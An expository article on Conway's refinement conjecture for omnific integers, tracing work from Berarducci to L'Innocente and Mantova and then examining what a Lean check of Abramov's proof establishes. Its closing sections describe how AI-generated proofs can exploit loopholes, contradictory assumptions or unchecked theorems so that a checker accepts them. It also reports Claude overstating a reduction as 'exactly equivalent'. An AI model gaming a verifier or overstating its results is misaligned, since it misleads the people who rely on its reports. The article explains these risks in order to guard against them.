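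Refinement nevertheless works in the simplest cases. For ω·ω = ω^(3/2)·ω^(1/2), one can take e = ω, f = 1 and g = h = ω^(1/2). More generally, if x + y = u + v for non-negative exponents, then ω^x·ω^y = ω^u·ω^v, and e can be ω raised to the smaller of x and u. Subtraction gives the other exponents, none of which is negative.

The divisors that are not powers can also fit into a grid. The product above equals ω^(ω/2)·ω^(ω/2), and ω + 1 divides ω^(ω/2) for the same reason it divides ω^ω. So e = ω + 1, f = 1, g = ω^(ω/2)/(ω + 1) and h = ω^(ω/2) form a refinement. These examples make the conjecture plausible, but they are easy because their factors are known explicitly. The conjecture also covers infinite sums whose divisors nobody can simply list.

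### Why refinement is the most one can hope for

The omnific integers are not a GCD domain, because ω and √2·ω have no greatest common divisor. Let d be any common divisor. The quotients y = ω/d and √2·y are both omnific integers, so their constant terms are ordinary integers. If the constant term of y is n, then that of √2·y is √2·n, which is an integer only if n = 0. Both constant terms are therefore 0, so half of each quotient is also an omnific integer, and 2d is a common divisor too. But 2d does not divide d, because 1/2 is not an omnific integer, so d is not a greatest common divisor.

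One might blame this on the mixture of real coefficients and integer constant terms. An earlier example from L'Innocente and Mantova shows that the difficulty goes deeper. They compare two infinite sums:

ω + ω^(1/2) + ω^(1/3) + … and ω² + ω + ω^(2/3) + …

The first sum has exponents 1/n and the second has exponents 2/n. Their common divisors are exactly the non-zero omnific integers whose largest exponent is 0 or infinitesimal. Multiplying any of these by ω^(1/ω) gives another, so again there is no greatest one. The argument would still work if the constant term could be any real number.

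The omnific integers lack unique factorisation and greatest common divisors, so refinement is the strongest property in the chain that they could still have. Abramov's machine-checked proof implies that they are an example of a ring with refinement that is not a GCD domain.

Refinement can also fail in rings of infinite series. L'Innocente and Mantova point out that it fails for series with real coefficients and only rational exponents. A counterexample starts from four series outside that ring. Let e and h be sums of powers of ω with exponents r – √2, where the r are fractions decreasing towards √2. Let f and g be sums of powers of ω with exponents √2 – s, where the s are fractions increasing towards √2. The sequences of fractions should differ enough that none of the four series is a real multiple of another.

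The √2 cancels in each of the products ef, gh, eg and fh, leaving only rational exponents, so all four products belong to the ring, and (ef)(gh) = (eg)(fh). But Pitteloud proved in *Existence of prime elements in rings of generalized power series* that series of this shape are prime when any real exponents are allowed. In that larger ring, the pieces of any refinement must therefore be e, f, g and h, apart from real constants. None of the four has rational exponents, so the smaller ring contains no refinement. The omnific integers avoid this particular failure because they allow irrational exponents, and the four pieces are omnific integers.

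### The conjectures of 1976

Conway made two conjectures about factorisation in *On Numbers and Games*. One is the refinement conjecture, and the other is about a single number,

1 + ω + ω^(1/2) + ω^(1/3) + ω^(1/4) + …,

which he conjectured to be irreducible. Harry Gonshor, who published a book on surreal numbers in 1986, asked whether it is also prime.

Without the constant term 1, this series would be divisible by 2 and so could not be irreducible. If it had only finitely many terms, it would be a finite sum of rational powers, which always splits. A finite sum can also avoid splitting if it has an irrational exponent, and the usual example is ω^√2 + ω + 1.

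Published accounts differ on who asked what. *Irreducibility in generalized power series* (Fornasiero, Lavi and colleagues, 2024) credits Conway with the conjecture that the infinite series is irreducible. L'Innocente and Mantova also credited him with it in 2017, and credited Gonshor with the suggestion that the series is prime. But their own 2024 paper cites page 46 of Conway's book for the stronger conjecture that the series is prime, and cites Gonshor for a question about ω^√2 + ω + 1 instead. L'Innocente and Mantova also co-wrote the paper with Fornasiero, so they published both versions in the same year.

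Alessandro Berarducci proved in 2000 that the series is irreducible, and later work, starting with Pitteloud's, showed that it is prime, so the disagreement does not affect what mathematicians now know about the series. It does affect how closely Conway's two conjectures are connected. If his first conjecture was only that the series is irreducible, then the two conjectures together would imply a positive answer to Gonshor's question, since refinement makes every irreducible prime. A proof that the series was irreducible but not prime would have disproved the refinement conjecture.

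## How mathematicians narrowed the conjecture, 1976 to 2024

The exponents of an omnific integer are surreal numbers, so they can be as complicated as the omnific integers themselves. In his 1986 book, Gonshor observed that one can attack both of Conway's conjectures by studying series with real exponents instead, as L'Innocente and Mantova recount. Later authors did this, and by 2024 they had settled the conjecture about the single number and turned most of the refinement conjecture into a question about which series are prime.

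### Series with real exponents

Let K be a field of characteristic 0, meaning a number system with division, such as the real numbers, in which no sum 1 + 1 + … + 1 equals 0. The ring K((ℝ^(≤0))) consists of all generalised power series in t with coefficients in K and real exponents that are zero or negative. Because t stands for 1/ω, a series in this ring looks like an omnific integer with real exponents, except that its constant term can be any member of K.

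The units of this ring are the non-zero constants, so dividing a series by 2 no longer counts as factorising it. Take the series

s = t^(–1) + t^(–1/2) + t^(–1/3) + …,

which is Conway's number without its constant term. Among the omnific integers, s is not irreducible because 2 divides it, but in K((ℝ^(≤0))) 2 is only a unit. Powers of t still split without end, just as powers of ω do.

Mathematicians measure the length of a series by the order type of its support, the ordinal that counts the exponents from the lowest up. The degree of the series is the largest α such that ω^α is at most this order type.

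The series t^(–√2) + t^(–1) + 1 has exponents –√2, –1 and 0, so its order type is 3. Since 3 is at least ω^0 = 1 but less than ω, its degree is 0. Every non-zero series with finitely many terms has degree 0.

The exponents of Conway's series 1 + s are –1, –1/2, –1/3 and so on, followed by 0. They form an infinite sequence with one more exponent after it, so the order type is ω + 1 and the degree is 1.

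The square of s has degree 2. Its exponents are the numbers –1/m – 1/n. For a fixed m, they increase towards –1/m as n grows, so there is an infinite sequence of exponents just below –1, another just below –1/2, another just below –1/3, and so on. Infinitely many sequences of length ω, one after another, have order type ω². (L'Innocente and Mantova's own example of degree 2 is a slip. It is the sum of t^(–1/((m+1)(n+1))) over all m and n, but these exponents all have the form –1/k, so the order type is only ω and the degree is 1.)

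### Berarducci's measure

The degree of an ordinary polynomial is useful because degrees add up when polynomials are multiplied. A polynomial of degree 1 cannot be the product of two non-constant ones, for example. Order types do not behave as well, because terms can cancel. Two series of order type 2 can have a product of order type 2 instead of 4:

(t^(–1) + 1)(t^(–1) – 1) = t^(–2) – 1

Infinitely many terms can cancel too. Fornasiero and colleagues take exponents s₁, s₂, s₃, … that increase towards 0 and satisfy no linear equation with rational coefficients. They multiply the sum of all t^(sₙ) by the same sum with alternating signs. For different m and n, the coefficient of t^(sₘ+sₙ) is (–1)^m + (–1)^n, which is 0 when one of m and n is odd and the other even. The exponents of these cancelled terms alone have order type ω².

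Berarducci avoided the problem in 2000 by measuring only what a series does close to the exponent 0. His order-value is an ordinal with the following definition:

- It is 0 if all the exponents stay below some negative number.
- It is 1 if the series is a non-zero constant plus a series of that kind.
- Otherwise it is the smallest order type one can reach by subtracting a constant and a series whose exponents stay below some negative number.

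1 + s has order-value ω and s² has order-value ω². The series t^(–1)s² + s has order type ω² + ω, but its order-value is ω, because all the exponents of t^(–1)s² are below –1.

Berarducci proved that the order-value of a product is the natural product of the order-values of its factors, which L'Innocente and Mantova describe as the difficult key result of his paper. Natural sums and products of ordinals work like those of polynomials. One writes each ordinal as a sum of decreasing powers of ω and collects like terms, so the natural sum of ω² + ω and ω + 3 is ω² + 2ω + 3. The natural product of ω^α and ω^β is ω raised to the natural sum of α and β. Both operations are commutative, unlike the usual addition of ordinals, in which 1 + ω equals ω but ω + 1 is larger.

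Suppose that 1 + s = cd. Order-values are 0 or powers of ω, and the natural product of the order-values of c and d is ω. One factor, say c, must therefore have order-value 1, so c is a non-zero constant apart from terms whose exponents are all below some negative number.

This doesn't yet make c a constant. The series t^(–1) – 1 also has order-value 1, and its product with 1 + s has order-value ω even though that product is reducible. Berarducci solved this by applying the measure at every exponent, not just at 0. To measure a series at γ, one discards the terms with exponents above γ, multiplies the rest by t^(–γ) so that γ moves to 0, and takes the order-value. The critical point of the series is the lowest γ where the result is as large as possible.

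The critical point of a product is the sum of the critical points of its factors. The terms of a product near γ come from pairs of exponents that add up to γ. If γ is below the sum of the two critical points, at least one exponent in each pair is below the critical point of its series, where that series has a smaller value.

For 1 + s, the value at 0 is ω and the value at any negative exponent is at most 1, so the critical point is 0. Critical points are never positive, so c and d must both have critical point 0. The value of c at 0 is 1, and its value at every negative exponent must be smaller, so it must be 0. A term of c with a negative exponent would make the value there at least 1, so c has no such terms. Therefore c is a constant, and 1 + s is irreducible.

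Berarducci proved more generally that if a series has order type ω, ω^ω, ω^(ω²) or any other ordinal of the form ω^(ω^α), and no negative power of t divides it, then the series is irreducible and stays irreducible when one adds 1. He also proved that t^(–√2) + t^(–1) + 1 is irreducible, and he carried both results over to the omnific integers, which settled Conway's conjecture about the single number.

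### From irreducible to prime

Refinement requires every irreducible element of a ring to be prime. Pitteloud proved in 2001 that series of order type ω or ω + 1 are prime if they have order-value ω. In 2006 Biljakovic, Kochetov and Kuhlmann observed that these series remain prime in larger rings, including the omnific integers. Conway's number is therefore prime as well as irreducible.

Pitteloud's method resembles division with remainder. It is easiest to follow for germs. Two series have the same germ if their difference has only exponents below some negative number, so a germ records what a series does close to 0. Suppose that a has order-value ω and that ab = cd as germs. Pitteloud showed that a divides c or d up to an error of smaller order-value. If it is c, then c = ae + c′ for some e, where c′ has a smaller order-value than c. Substituting this into ab = cd gives

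a(b – ed) = c′d.

This equation has the same form as ab = cd, but the product has a smaller order-value. Either a divides one of the factors exactly, or the step applies again. Since no sequence of ordinals decreases forever, the process must stop, and then a divides c or d.

L'Innocente and Mantova used this argument in 2017 to prove that every germ of order-value ω is prime. They deduced that germs of order-value up to ω³ have only one factorisation into irreducibles. If a germ of order-value ω² or ω³ is reducible, one of its factors must have order-value ω, because 2 = 1 + 1 and 3 = 1 + 2 are the only ways to split these exponents. That factor is prime, so it appears in every other factorisation and one can cancel it. This deduction fails at ω⁴ because 4 is also 2 + 2, so both factors may have order-value ω², and nobody had proved that irreducible germs of that order-value are prime.

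Berarducci had conjectured that every non-zero germ has a unique factorisation into irreducibles. L'Innocente and Mantova added a similar conjecture about what they call germ-like series, whose order type equals their order-value or exceeds it by 1 because of a constant term. The difficulty in both conjectures, as in Conway's, is to show that two different-looking sets of irreducible factors are the same.

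### The degree of a product

L'Innocente and Mantova took the next step in an October 2017 preprint, a revised version of which appeared in *Advances in Mathematics* in 2024. Their main tool is the degree, which is an ordinal for every series except 0 and depends on the whole support. Berarducci's order-value, by contrast, is 0 for many non-zero series, such as t^(–1)s, so it cannot distinguish them.

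They proved that the degree of a product is the natural sum of the degrees of its factors. The proof in L'Innocente and Mantova's preprint separates out the earliest part of each series that has the full degree. This gives b = b₁t^x + b′ and c = c₁t^y + c′. The order types of b₁ and c₁ are powers of ω, their exponents have least upper bound 0, and the exponents of b′ and c′ are at least x and y. Multiplying out gives four products:

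bc = b₁c₁t^(x+y) + b₁c′t^x + b′c₁t^y + b′c′

The proof then uses only exponents up to x + y. Berarducci's work shows that the degree of b₁c₁t^(x+y) is the natural sum of the degrees of b and c. In this range the other three products have smaller degrees, so they cannot cancel this term. The degree of bc is therefore at least this natural sum, and a simple count of possible exponents shows it cannot be larger.

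One consequence is that a series of order type ω is never the product of two series with infinite support. A series of order type ω has degree 1, but the product would have degree at least 2 because each factor has degree at least 1.

Such a series can still have a factor with finite support, as t^(–1)s does, but that factor must be a single term. If it had two or more terms, the exponents of the product would accumulate at two or more points, whereas an order type of ω allows only one. So a series with order type ω is irreducible if no negative power of t divides it.

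The degree also allowed L'Innocente and Mantova to drop some of the earlier conditions. Berarducci's and Pitteloud's series had to have exponents that accumulate at 0, with at most a constant term after them. The new results allow the exponents to accumulate earlier, with more terms after that point. For example, the omnific integer

ω² + ω^(3/2) + ω^(4/3) + … + ω^(1/3) + 1

is prime, although its infinitely many exponents 1 + 1/n accumulate at 1.

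### The factorisation theorem

The central result of the paper, Theorem A, is about factorising any non-zero series in K((ℝ^(≤0))). In the preprint's form, every such series b can be written as

b = p·c₁·c₂ ⋯ cₙ,

where p has finite support and each cᵢ is irreducible with infinite support. The finite factor p is unique apart from multiplication by a constant. For example, (t^(–1) – 1)(1 + s) has p = t^(–1) – 1 and a single infinite factor, 1 + s.

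The proof begins by finding a largest finite divisor of b, meaning a divisor with finite support that every other such divisor divides. L'Innocente and Mantova write the part of b with the highest degree as a sum q₁C₁ + … + qₘCₘ, where the qᵢ have finite support and the Cᵢ are linearly independent series. A series with finite support divides this part exactly when it divides every qᵢ, so the part's largest finite divisor is the greatest common divisor of the qᵢ. This exists because the series with finite support form a GCD domain. The rest of b has a smaller degree, so they can repeat the procedure on it and take the greatest common divisor of the results.

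Dividing b by its largest finite divisor leaves a series whose only finite divisors are constants. If this series is neither constant nor irreducible, it is a product of two series with infinite support. Both factors have smaller degrees than the product, so the splitting ends after finitely many steps.

The degree of b limits how many infinite factors b can have. When the degree is written as a sum of powers of ω, the sum has at least one term for each infinite factor. Since 1 = ω^0, a series of degree 3 = 1 + 1 + 1 has at most three infinite factors. A series of order type ω^ω has degree ω, a single power of ω, so it has only one infinite factor.

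L'Innocente and Mantova show that p is unique by proving that the largest finite divisor of a product is the product of the largest finite divisors of its factors. An irreducible series with infinite support has no finite divisors except constants, so the largest finite divisor of b must come from p alone.

The finite factor may split without end, as t^(–1) – 1 does, but mathematicians have understood such factorisations since Joseph Ritt studied them in 1927. L'Innocente and Mantova call an element primal if, whenever it divides a product cd, it is the product of a divisor of c and a divisor of d. A ring has refinement exactly when all its elements are primal. L'Innocente and Mantova proved that every series with finite support is primal, so the finite factor does not obstruct refinement. Their result also answered Gonshor's question about ω^√2 + ω + 1 by showing that it is prime, since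 Berarducci had already proved it irreducible and every primal irreducible is prime.

### Why only the infinite irreducibles matter

L'Innocente and Mantova derive from Theorem A that K((ℝ^(≤0))) has refinement exactly when every irreducible series with infinite support is prime. One direction holds in any ring. For the converse, suppose that every irreducible with infinite support is prime, and compare two factorisations of the same series:

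p·c₁ ⋯ cₙ = q·d₁ ⋯ dₘ

Here p and q have finite support, and the other factors are irreducible with infinite support. Since c₁ is prime, it divides q or one of the dⱼ. It cannot divide q, because a multiple of c₁ has degree at least 1 and q has degree 0, so it divides some dⱼ. Since dⱼ is irreducible, c₁ and dⱼ are equal apart from a constant, and they cancel. Repeating this for c₂, c₃ and so on pairs off all the factors with infinite support.

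The infinite factors of a series are therefore unique, so the divisors of p·c₁ ⋯ cₙ are exactly the products of a divisor of p and some of the cᵢ. Any two series then have a greatest common divisor, which is the product of the greatest common divisor of their finite factors and the infinite factors they share. This makes the ring a GCD domain, and every GCD domain has refinement.

In this ring, being a GCD domain, having refinement and having only prime irreducibles are equivalent. This made the problem more concrete, because mathematicians could check whether a single irreducible series is prime instead of comparing all factorisations of all series. Irreducible series of order type ω, ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on were known to be prime, as were some others of degree 1. There was no general result for irreducibles of higher degree, though Pommersheim and Shahriari had shown in 2006 that some exist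 with order type ω².

### Back to the omnific integers

The 2024 paper works out in detail the two steps needed to move from real exponents to surreal ones. The first step is to sort exponents by size. Two positive exponents belong to the same Archimedean class if neither is infinitely larger than the other. For example, 1/3, √2 and 2 + 1/ω belong to one class, ω and ω/7 to another, and 1/ω to a third.

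An omnific integer with exponents from several classes always splits. In ω^ω + ω + 1, the part from the lower class and the constant term make up ω + 1, which divides ω^ω. It therefore divides the whole number:

ω^ω + ω + 1 = (ω + 1)(ω^ω/(ω + 1) + 1)

In each of the two factors, all non-zero exponents belong to one class and the constant term is 1. L'Innocente and Mantova call an omnific integer reduced if its non-zero exponents belong to one class and its constant term is 0 or 1. Ordinary non-zero integers also count as reduced.

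The other step turns a reduced omnific integer into a series with real exponents. One splits each exponent into a real multiple of a fixed exponent and an infinitely smaller remainder, and moves the remainder into the coefficient. For example,

ω^(2+1/ω) + 3ω² + ω = (ω^(1/ω) + 3)ω² + ω.

The right-hand side has the real exponents 2 and 1. Its coefficients come from the field L of all series with real coefficients and exponents infinitely smaller than those of the class in question. So the number belongs to K((ℝ^(≤0))) with K = L, and Theorem A applies to it. This is why the theory has to allow coefficient fields much larger than the real numbers.

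The remaining difference is in the constant term, which can be any member of L in L((ℝ^(≤0))) but must be an ordinary integer in an omnific integer. This is enough to make refinement fail in some rings, such as the ring of omnific integers whose exponents are all real. In that ring, ω divides the product of √2·ω and ω + ω^(1/2) + ω^(1/3) + …. If refinement held, ω would be the product of a divisor of √2·ω and a divisor of the infinite sum. But the exponents of the sum come arbitrarily close to 0, so no positive real power of ω divides it, and the divisor of the sum would have to be an ordinary integer n. The other factor would then be ω/n, which does not divide √2·ω because the quotient, √2·n, is not an integer.

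With surreal exponents the same example works, because

ω = ω^(1–1/ω)·ω^(1/ω).

The factor ω^(1–1/ω) divides √2·ω with quotient √2·ω^(1/ω), which is an omnific integer. The factor ω^(1/ω) divides the infinite sum, since 1/ω is smaller than every 1/n. A non-integer constant such as √2 can always be multiplied by a smaller power of ω to give an omnific integer. L'Innocente and Mantova use this fact to prove that a reduced omnific integer, other than an ordinary integer, is primal exactly when the corresponding series in L((ℝ^(≤0))) is primal.

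### Was the question equivalent to Conway's?

When Claude chose the problem, it told Abramov that Conway's conjecture was "exactly equivalent" to the question of whether every irreducible in K((ℝ^(≤0))) with infinite support is prime. The paper supports much of this claim, but not all of it.

The paper proves one direction, that if the omnific integers have refinement, then so does L((ℝ^(≤0))) for each of the fields L. Every irreducible in those rings would then be prime, by the corollary of Theorem A.

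In the other direction, suppose refinement holds in all the rings L((ℝ^(≤0))). Then every reduced omnific integer is primal. A product of two primal elements is also primal, because one can split the factors in turn. Every omnific integer with exponents from only finitely many Archimedean classes is a finite product of reduced ones, so it is primal too.

But an omnific integer can have exponents from infinitely many classes. An example is

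ω + ω^(1/ω) + ω^(1/ω²) + … + 1.

Splitting off the highest class leaves a number of the same kind, so the process never ends. L'Innocente and Mantova define an infinite product to describe the factors of such numbers, but their results on primal elements cover only finite products. Proving the full equivalence requires showing that the choices made in each class fit together into two omnific integers. That may not be very hard, but it is an extra argument. Claude's summary also left K unspecified, and an answer for real coefficients alone would not have been enough.

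The inaccuracy could not have made Abramov's result wrong. His formal statement is about the omnific integers, not series with real exponents, so the proof had to supply whatever was missing from the reduction.

### Random series

Fornasiero and colleagues showed that irreducible series of higher degree are very common. If they had been rare, mathematicians could have hoped to check them family by family. The group calls a series random if either its coefficients satisfy no polynomial equation with rational coefficients, or its non-zero exponents and the non-zero points where they accumulate satisfy no linear equation with rational coefficients.

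Their main theorem concerns random series whose order type is a power ω^α and whose exponents have least upper bound 0. For every positive whole number α, and for many infinite ordinals α, all these series are irreducible, and they remain so when one adds a series of the same kind with a smaller order type. The smallest α that the theorem does not cover is 3ω + 2. A further theorem extends the result to some series whose order type is not a power of ω.

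The case of order type ω² shows why randomness prevents factorisation. If such a series is a product bc of two non-constant series, then b and c both have order type ω. The exponents of bc accumulate at infinitely many points γ. Close to each γ, the product looks like a combination of b and c with constant coefficients, much as the derivative of a product combines its two factors. So all these local patterns are combinations of the same two series, apart from constants. In a random series the local patterns are independent of each other, so neither a product of two series nor a finite sum of such products can produce them.

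Fornasiero and colleagues conjectured, but did not prove, that every random series whose exponents have least upper bound 0 is irreducible, whatever its order type. Their theorems establish irreducibility but not primality, so they added a vast number of irreducible series on which the refinement conjecture might have failed.

### What follows from Abramov's theorem

Abramov's theorem shows that refinement holds for all omnific integers, including those with exponents from infinitely many Archimedean classes. Every irreducible omnific integer is therefore prime, so questions like Gonshor's no longer need to be answered one number at a time.

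L'Innocente and Mantova's results imply that the rings L((ℝ^(≤0))) that arise from the omnific integers also have refinement and are GCD domains. The omnific integers themselves are not a GCD domain. The difference comes from the members of L, which are constants in these rings, where a greatest common divisor is unique only up to a constant. Among the omnific integers, the same constants are genuine divisors, and there is no largest one to choose.

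The result also carries over to series with real coefficients. Let L be the field whose exponents are infinitesimal. Let b and c be non-zero series in ℝ((ℝ^(≤0))), and let g be their greatest common divisor in L((ℝ^(≤0))), scaled so that the coefficient of its lowest power of t is 1. For a surreal number δ, multiply each power ω^γ inside a coefficient by e^r, where r is the coefficient of ω^δ in the normal form of γ. This preserves sums and products, and it leaves b and c unchanged because their coefficients are real. It therefore turns g into a greatest common divisor of b and c with the same scaling, which must be g itself. Since this holds for every δ, the coefficients of g contain no power ω^γ except ω⁰, so they are real numbers.

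Any two series in ℝ((ℝ^(≤0))) therefore have a greatest common divisor in that ring, and all its irreducibles are prime. So the infinite factors in Theorem A are unique when the coefficients are real. This confirms L'Innocente and Mantova's conjecture about germ-like series in that case, because they had already shown that such series are products of irreducibles. Berarducci's conjecture about germs does not follow in the same way, because two products with the same germ may be different series, with different terms at lower exponents.

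L'Innocente and Mantova also asked whether refinement holds for series with rational exponents if one treats every power of t as a unit. Without that change refinement fails, as the example with √2 in the exponents showed. With real coefficients the answer is now yes, by a similar argument. Take the greatest common divisor of two such series among the series with real exponents, scaled so that it begins with the term 1. For any irrational number x, there is a function h that satisfies h(u + v) = h(u) + h(v) and is 0 at every rational number but not at x. Multiplying each t^u by e^(h(u)) leaves the two original series unchanged, and therefore their greatest common divisor too, so t^x cannot occur in the divisor. All the divisor's exponents are therefore rational.

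None of this helps decide whether a particular series is irreducible. Fornasiero and colleagues' conjecture about random series remains a separate problem, although any irreducible random series with real coefficients will also be prime.

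## What a Lean check of the proof establishes

Abramov offered a Lean check in place of a review by mathematicians, so confidence in his theorem depends on what such a check covers. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, discussed the general question in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (12 November 2026), a post on the blog of Xena, his project for mathematicians learning Lean. The month before, OpenAI had released 722 mathematics papers at once, about 45 per cent of them with some Lean code. Buzzard thinks Lean code can provide important evidence, but that AI-generated code has to pass some tests first. He wrote that some people might take the code as a guarantee, while others might dismiss it because Lean has had bugs and AI models exploit loopholes.

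The Spanish technology site Xataka lists four questions that Buzzard set out as tests. Is the statement the right one? Does the code compile? Does the code prove exactly that statement? Does it exploit a flaw in Lean?

### Tactics, terms and the kernel

A finished Lean proof is one long expression, called the proof term, that spells out every logical step. People and AI models almost always build it with tactics, which are short commands that run small programs to generate parts of the term. For example, the tactic `ring` proves identities that follow from the laws of algebra, such as (ef)(gh) = (eg)(fh). It brings both sides into the same standard form and outputs a term that records the laws it used.

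Lean's elaborator runs the tactics and fills in details the author left out. It is large, and users can extend it. The kernel is small and only checks the finished term against the rules of Lean's logic. If a bug in `ring` produces a faulty term, the kernel rejects it. According to the Lean reference manual, bugs in tactics therefore do not threaten soundness, the property that the system never accepts a proof of a false statement. For the same reason, nobody has to trust the AI model that wrote the tactics, even if it guessed or tried thousands of variants.

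### Axioms and gaps

Ordinary mathematics needs a few principles that Lean's basic rules do not supply, so Lean adds three standard axioms:

- `propext`: two statements are equal if each implies the other.
- `Quot.sound`: if a definition treats two objects as the same, they become equal in the new type that results.
- `Classical.choice`: one can pick a member of any non-empty type, even without a rule for picking it.

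Conway's { | } and {–1 | 1} are different constructions of the surreal number 0. In a Lean version that starts from the constructions, the axiom `Quot.sound` makes them equal as numbers.

A Lean file can also contain gaps. The keyword `sorry` stands in for a missing proof, so an author can outline an argument and fill in the parts later. Lean compiles the file with a warning and records the gap as an axiom named `sorryAx`.

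Authors can also declare their own axioms. Someone working on the refinement conjecture might declare L'Innocente and Mantova's factorisation theorem as an axiom, to avoid proving it in Lean. The result would then depend on their paper being right and on the author having copied the theorem correctly. In a discussion on the Lean forum, Jason Rute (2025) could imagine a proof that takes an important earlier result as an axiom because it is too hard to formalise, but he warned that every axiom makes the proof "twice as hard to trust".

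The command `#print axioms` lists every axiom a theorem depends on, including those it inherits from other theorems. Lean's guide to validating proofs recommends checking that only the three standard axioms appear. An extra axiom appears when a proof uses compiled code for a long calculation, because the kernel has not repeated the calculation.

### Is the statement the right one?

Buzzard illustrates this question with a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem, a one-line Lean statement that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3. Lean compiles the statement, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

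People would soon notice that mistake, since nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that makes a statement easier to prove is more dangerous, because then the proof succeeds. The Lean code can also prove a correct but lesser result. Xena gives the example of an OpenAI paper on Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960. The main theorem in the accompanying Lean code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. For about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems that came with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI had never claimed that it did.

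A simplified Lean version of Conway's conjecture could look like this:

```
theorem refinement (a b c d : Omnific) (eq : a * b = c * d) :
    ∃ e f g h : Omnific,
      a = e * f ∧ b = g * h ∧ c = e * g ∧ d = f * h
```

The assumptions come before the last colon of the first line, and the conclusion comes after it. The symbol ∃ means "there are" and ∧ means "and". Anyone who knows the conjecture can compare these lines with it. The statement needs no exception for 0, because the refinement property also holds when a factor is 0. `Omnific` is the difficult part to check, because it is only a name. Its meaning, like that of multiplication, comes from a definition elsewhere in the code.

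Suppose an author wants to use Norton's definition, by which x is an omnific integer if it is the oldest number between x – 1 and x + 1. Suppose the author forgets the word "oldest" and requires only that x lie between x – 1 and x + 1. Every surreal number does, so `Omnific` now includes 1/2, √2 and 1/ω. The surreal numbers allow division, which makes the theorem trivial. If a is not 0, one can take

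e = a, f = 1, g = c/a and h = d.

Then ef = a, eg = c and fh = d, and gh = cd/a = ab/a = b. For 10 × 21 = 6 × 35, the pieces are 10, 1, 3/5 and 35. The case a = 0 is just as easy. A student could write this proof in a few minutes. The kernel would rightly accept it, and the theorem would still be named `refinement`.

In this example, the short proof would make a reader suspicious. A subtler mistake would be to let the constant term be any real number. The theorem would then be about a different ring, but its proof could be as long as a proof of Conway's conjecture, so its length might not reveal the mistake. This change can affect whether a refinement exists. For example, ω·ω = (√2·ω)(ω/√2) has no refinement among ordinary polynomials in ω with an integer constant term, but if any real constant term is allowed, e = ω, f = 1, g = √2 and h = ω/√2 form one.

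One way to catch an error in the definition is to prove simple facts about it as well. Under both faulty definitions, 1/2 is an omnific integer, so a Lean proof that 1/2 is not one would rule them out. A proof that every surreal number has exactly one integer part would too.

Proving a theorem in Lean can sometimes be evidence that the definitions in its statement are right. Buzzard makes this point about the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the building blocks of finite symmetry, which the company Axiom proved in Lean. He had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the definitions of the exceptional groups on the list. He wrote that by far the strongest evidence for these definitions is that Axiom's code proves the theorem. If a definition described the wrong group, the right one would normally be missing from the list and the theorem would be false. A proof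 of Conway's conjecture is weaker evidence for its definitions, because the statement can easily still be true with a wrong definition of "omnific integer".

Human readers therefore have to check the definitions, and how much they have to read varies widely. Buzzard mentions a Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture that relies on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib. The definitions for Axiom's theorem take up about 5,600 lines. Abramov links to the formal statement, which is on lines 246 to 257 of a file named `InlineConwayRefinement`, in a folder named `Standalone/Mathlib`. These names suggest that the file uses only Mathlib and contains all the other definitions. In that case, a reader would have to read at most 245 lines before the theorem, plus any Mathlib definitions those lines use.

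The length of a proof does not affect how hard its statement is to check. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge found with Claude in November 2026 has roughly 17 million lines, according to the Hindustan Times. Its statement was still easier to check than Abramov's because it uses a one-line definition that was already in Mathlib and that Alpöge had not written, as Xataka reports.

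For Abramov's theorem, the answer to Buzzard's question comes from a few people who told Abramov that the statement seems correct. He does not name them in his summary of the evidence, but anyone who knows Lean and surreal numbers can repeat their check in about a day.

### Too many numbers for a set

Readers of the statement also have to understand how Lean can have a type of surreal numbers. In ordinary set theory, the surreal numbers form a proper class, a collection too large to be a set. If a set S contained all of them, {S | } would be a surreal number greater than every surreal number, including itself. Conway avoids this contradiction by allowing only sets on the left and right.

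Lean avoids it by sorting types into levels, called universes. The integers and the real numbers are types at level 0. The collection of all types at level 0 is itself a type at level 1, and so on. In a typical Lean definition, the left and right options of a surreal number form families indexed by types from some level u. The type of all these surreal numbers is at level u + 1, so it is too large to index the options of one of its own members, and {S | } cannot be defined.

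Lean therefore has a system of surreal numbers for each level. Within a level, Conway's rule works as before, because every gap between two families of permitted size contains a number. One can think of a level as a universe of sets that satisfies the usual axioms of set theory, and of Lean's surreal numbers as the numbers Conway's construction produces there. An author can prove a theorem for all levels at once by leaving the level as a variable. An author cannot mix levels by accident, because numbers from different levels have different types, and Lean rejects an equation between them.

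### Does the code compile?

Compiling a Lean project means running the elaborator and the kernel on all its files, which can be difficult for a large project. When Anthropic formalised a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, it asked Buzzard to look at the 13 million lines of code. He put them in a sandbox, an isolated environment, because AI-generated code could in theory delete the files on his machine. The machine soon ran out of memory. Buzzard told Anthropic that he could not make any claims about the work until he had seen it compile. The company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the code compiled there.

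A project can also compile without errors even though Lean has never checked the proof, if the build leaves out the file with the main theorem. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* tells authors to make sure that the build includes this file.

Abramov's code compiled when it was checked by Palomar, a registry that works somewhat like a preprint server for Lean proofs. Kim Morrison launched Palomar in the summer of 2026, according to the timeline of the Lean FRO, the non-profit that develops Lean. Palomar records a snapshot of a public code repository, so later changes to the repository do not affect what it checked. Abramov's entry of 3 September is version 1, and his link to the formal statement also leads to a fixed snapshot.

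When Terence Tao announced the registry on What's new, he explained that it is not easy, especially for people who are not Lean experts, to tell whether a Lean repository proves what its author claims. They have to check that the proofs pass the type checker, that they contain no "cheats" such as extra axioms, and that the formal statement means the same as the informal one. A computer can do the first two checks but not the third.

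### Does it prove exactly that statement?

A reader can misjudge what Lean has proved even when the file compiles and the theorem looks correct. Lean lets authors define their own notation, so the symbol * in a theorem need not mean multiplication. It also lets them declare assumptions once for all the theorems that follow. If those assumptions contradict each other, any statement can be proved from them, and Rute mentions this as one simple way an AI could make a worthless proof look believable. A program inside the project can also try to add a theorem to Lean's records without sending it to the kernel. The tool lean4checker catches this by running the stored proofs through the kernel again.

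Lean's guide distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which are designed to mislead, and it counts unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious. This is a precaution and does not mean the model had bad intentions. A model pushed to produce something the checker accepts may find a loophole before it finds a proof.

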